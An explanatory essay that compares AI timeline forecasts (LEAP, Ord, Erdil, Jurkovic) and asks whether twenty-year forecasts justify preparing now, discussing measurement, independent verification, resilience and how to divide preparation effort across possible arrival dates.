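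Enthusiasts have a reason to predict advanced AI in twenty years, which is near enough to attract money and far enough away that nobody will check. Sceptics don't have the same incentive. Simon was promoting the field, while Erdil was arguing against people who expected AI sooner, and a later date would have made his case more striking. But a sceptic can also say "ten or twenty years" loosely, to mean "not now". Such a remark is weak evidence of a considered forecast, so Erdil's calculation deserves more weight than a phrase from an interview.

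The expected date for advanced AI has stayed about the same, whereas it would have moved later if AI were always 20 years away. The typical respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey, published in 2014, gave even odds of advanced AI by some year between 2040 and 2050. Twelve years later, the LEAP medians were 2047 and 2050, for a harder milestone. The respondents were different, so the comparison is rough, but the wait has shortened by a decade, and these groups' long timelines have become short largely because time has passed.

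### Whose forecasts have held up?

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thought a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

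Some of the misses were large. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on the LEAP panel. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd blames his early errors on forecasting a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

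If the same bias affects the long-range forecasts, 2047 and 2050 are too late. But Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Eighteen months is also a short test of forecasts that run to mid-century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and subject experts in the earlier tournament, so there is little reason to rank the groups by skill. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that simply continued the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

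Some sceptics also doubt that benchmark scores are a good guide to real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But it notes that people with this doubt, such as Erdil, can expect rapid gains and still have long timelines. The cautious forecasters have done better on economic effects. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The LEAP and Erdil milestones are both about doing people's jobs, so a forecaster who was badly wrong about FrontierMath could still be right about them.

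## Does a twenty-year forecast call for preparation now?

A forecast gives nobody a reason to act by itself. To get from "perhaps within twenty years" to "start now", Toner needs four claims:

1. The stakes are very high.
2. The chance of advanced AI within twenty years is substantial.
3. Preparation takes years.
4. The measures are worth having even if AI comes late.

Forecasters increasingly expect AI to matter a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP panel to rate how important AI will be, on a scale that includes "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century". Between the first and eighth rounds, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. It also became the most common choice among superforecasters, at 43%.

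An important technology need not be a dangerous one, though. Better measurement and more technical staff in government would be useful with any technology this important, whereas limits on what companies may build make sense mainly if AI could cause a catastrophe. A reader who accepts that AI is important but not that it is dangerous therefore has reason to support only part of Toner's programme. Toner still thinks the danger is real. Garrison Lovely interviewed her for "The AI doomers feel undeterred" in *MIT Technology Review*, and his post about the article, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, lists her among those explaining why they are still worried.

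The chance needed to justify a measure depends on what the measure costs. Suppose a measure would prevent harm worth ten times its cost if human-level AI arrived within twenty years, and would otherwise be useless. It is worth buying if the chance of AI arriving by then exceeds 10%. The LEAP medians imply a chance of a little under one half, assuming the milestone comes this century, and the measure would break even at Karnofsky's 10% from 2016. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away might put the chance at 1% and reasonably decline.

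### Why not wait ten years?

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues against waiting for clearer evidence, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He also expects ministers to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

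Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. On that forecast, a programme that starts in 2026 and needs 12 years has an even chance of finishing too late. If it starts five years later, it finishes in 2043 and its chance of being ready in time drops to roughly 40%, judging from the other points Ord gives on his distribution. A government that wanted an 80% chance of being ready would have to finish by about 2031, because Ord sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

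If a sceptic puts the median at 2047, by the same calculation a 12-year programme could start as late as 2035, but with an even chance of finishing too late. Few governments would accept those odds for a flood barrier. However, the calculation overstates the loss by treating an unfinished programme as worthless. Half a research programme or a partly staffed agency would still be of some use.

Whether 12 years is realistic depends on the task. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. International control of nuclear weapons, by contrast, took decades of diplomacy. Where preparation can't go faster, the alternative is to slow AI down. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence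 to 2040. A 12-year programme begun in 2026 would then finish two years before superintelligence.

### What Toner wants done

An online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of Toner's essay lists six priorities: better measurement of AI, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions), independent verification, international consensus on safety, and more technical capacity in government. According to Toner, people with short timelines were already calling for some of this before ChatGPT, including safety research and international consensus on which systems are too dangerous to build or deploy.

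Work on most of the list had begun by late 2026, but much of it was at an early stage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has published a first set of open questions in AI measurement, and concedes that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes the most advanced systems as "black boxes" that even their developers cannot fully understand. Alignment also remains unsolved.

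Independent verification has attracted the most political activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders could not reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims were accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what outsiders can now do and how much still depends on what the company lets them publish.

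Several proposals would make such checks routine. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by one of the originators of independent verification organisations, promotes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would create them. These organisations would test the models themselves instead of auditing a company's paperwork. The proposals differ most over what should happen when a model fails. Fathom, which developed the idea, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the bill would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

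International work has concentrated on testing. In November 2024, a group of governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since changed its name and refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Shared tests would help countries agree on which systems are unacceptable, but they aren't themselves an agreement. Within the US government, the clearest sign of growing technical capacity is an executive order. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* reports that the order uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

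### Would the work be wasted if AI came late?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressed this question in his newsletter eight days before Toner's essay appeared. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) separates "no regret" actions, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, from "regretful actions", which help only if it arrives very soon. The first group includes independent testing, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies.

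He gives three examples of regretful actions:

- Companies could adopt security so strict that it makes life miserable for their staff. If AI took longer than expected, this would slow progress, and the companies might abandon the measures as too onerous.
- Governments could require outside testing before release. Clark expects friction and a backlash, like the one in 2024 over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.
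- Campaigners could dramatise particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the harm didn't follow, people would take later warnings less seriously, and the publicity might give someone the idea.

Most of Toner's list looks like no-regret work. Better measurement and technically competent officials would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Verification could fit either of Clark's categories, because he has no reservations about building a supply of independent testers but thinks forcing companies to use them is costly.

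Clark then asks whether the no-regret actions would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answers "almost certainly not!" This exposes a limit in Toner's argument, which gives sceptics a reason to start preparing but little reason to hurry. Their own dates justify only measures that are cheap or useful anyway, so a sceptic can consistently fund measurement research and still oppose compulsory testing.

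Modest measures can still make it easier to decide later whether to take more burdensome ones. Without outside evaluators, for example, the public would have had only Anthropic's word for how fast its models were improving in 2026.

The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US thinks people pay too much attention to dates. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she writes that the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a strong proposal shouldn't depend on every new forecast. She proposes an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed. The case for a pause doesn't depend on the date for someone who already agrees with her about the danger, but a sceptic who expects fifteen more years of useful and manageable systems would give up a great deal by accepting one.

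### If AI's effects spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known alternative to Toner's view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world at about the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability affects the economy. In a set of slides on the argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If so, the date when somebody first builds human-level AI matters much less than Toner supposes, because society will have years to adjust afterwards.

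One reply is that AI may not stay at human level long enough for that. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will go from the human range to clearly superhuman in less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. On those figures, superhuman systems would probably arrive before businesses had finished adopting human-level ones. The blog cites chess and Go, where programs went from beating professionals to beating everyone within a few years. Both games have clear rules, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI would improve at other tasks.

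In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption supports their forecast for jobs but not their view of misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their view of misuse relies instead on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

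Their main example is software security. Automated tools have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a while when the internet was new, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They recommend helping such places test their defences, paying people who report flaws, and screening synthetic-biology orders more carefully.

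Toner took a similar position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published the same week as her timelines essay. She argues against trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely. The first system with a given ability may be enormously expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only one good gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore have to become steadily more invasive, even as it became less effective.

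Toner proposes preparing while only a few companies have an ability, a period she calls an "adaptation buffer". Everyone else can see what is coming and prepare by, for example, training the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment or developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or forecasting specific abilities earlier. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

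A twenty-year forecast for human-level AI is a poor guide to how long anyone has to prepare for a particular threat. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". They count access through a company's servers as well as downloadable models, so their figure isn't directly comparable with Toner's couple of years. But an infrastructure operator would struggle to overhaul its security in either period, so much of the work has to start before the dangerous ability exists.

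Toner and the two Princeton authors almost entirely agree on the need to prepare, and disagree mostly about which preparations to make. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two say the word "normal" was never meant to trivialise the task of adapting. They list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both camps want, and complain that the federal government had taken no concrete action on them. They blame a political system that is bad at work requiring many agencies to cooperate, which is a reason to begin early.

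Resilience doesn't cover everything on Toner's list. She says her buffers may fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive at once, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against systems that escape human control. People have long experience with the misuse of new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Her approach to that danger needs alignment research and international agreement, and the case for both depends on taking the danger seriously.

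### If only a year or two is left

Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, thinks little time is left for slow preparation. By February 2026, his median for AGI, assuming no deliberate slowdown, had moved later, to the end of 2029. In November he moved it earlier, to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment, as he explains in a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*.

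In the sequel to that post, Jurkovic puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. He reasons that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause, or something close to one, within the next 6 to 12 months. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to pay off in that time. He wants them to press the AI companies to slow down voluntarily, lobby California to require a slowdown, or lobby Washington if a much more serious incident than any so far makes politicians receptive.

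Jurkovic's advice follows from his dates, but it is a regretful action in Clark's sense. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2032, people who gave up long projects in 2026 will have lost years of work, and the public will remember the false alarm. Ord expects similar trouble when 2027 passes, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. Jurkovic's median also moved by about two years in nine months, so it is a shaky basis for redirecting most of a profession. He recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure AI progress and investigate incidents that happen inside the labs. This is close to the measurement and verification Toner wanted, but on a much tighter schedule.

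### Dividing the effort

Ord recommends that society spread its work across a range of possible arrival dates, with somewhat more aimed at early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared then. The rest should go to projects that take longer but can achieve more, such as founding organisations, training researchers and doing basic research. He gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, it keeps 80% of its expected value despite the risk of coming too late.

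He adds that a late arrival would happen in a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead the field, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. Plans tailored to today's companies and politicians would be much less useful by then, but it would still help to have officials who understand the technology.

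A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with much of Forethought's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because their effort would achieve more there. The commenter argued that less will have changed, so it is easier to design interventions that suit the circumstances. The danger is also greater, so most interventions could prevent more harm, and people tend to think more practically about a problem that is close. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord partly agrees, accepting that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

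The disagreement is mostly about people who already work on AI risk. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi shares Ord's worry that they put too much into plans for AGI within ten years. But Ord thinks governments, universities and the wider public should do more to prepare for AGI arriving early.
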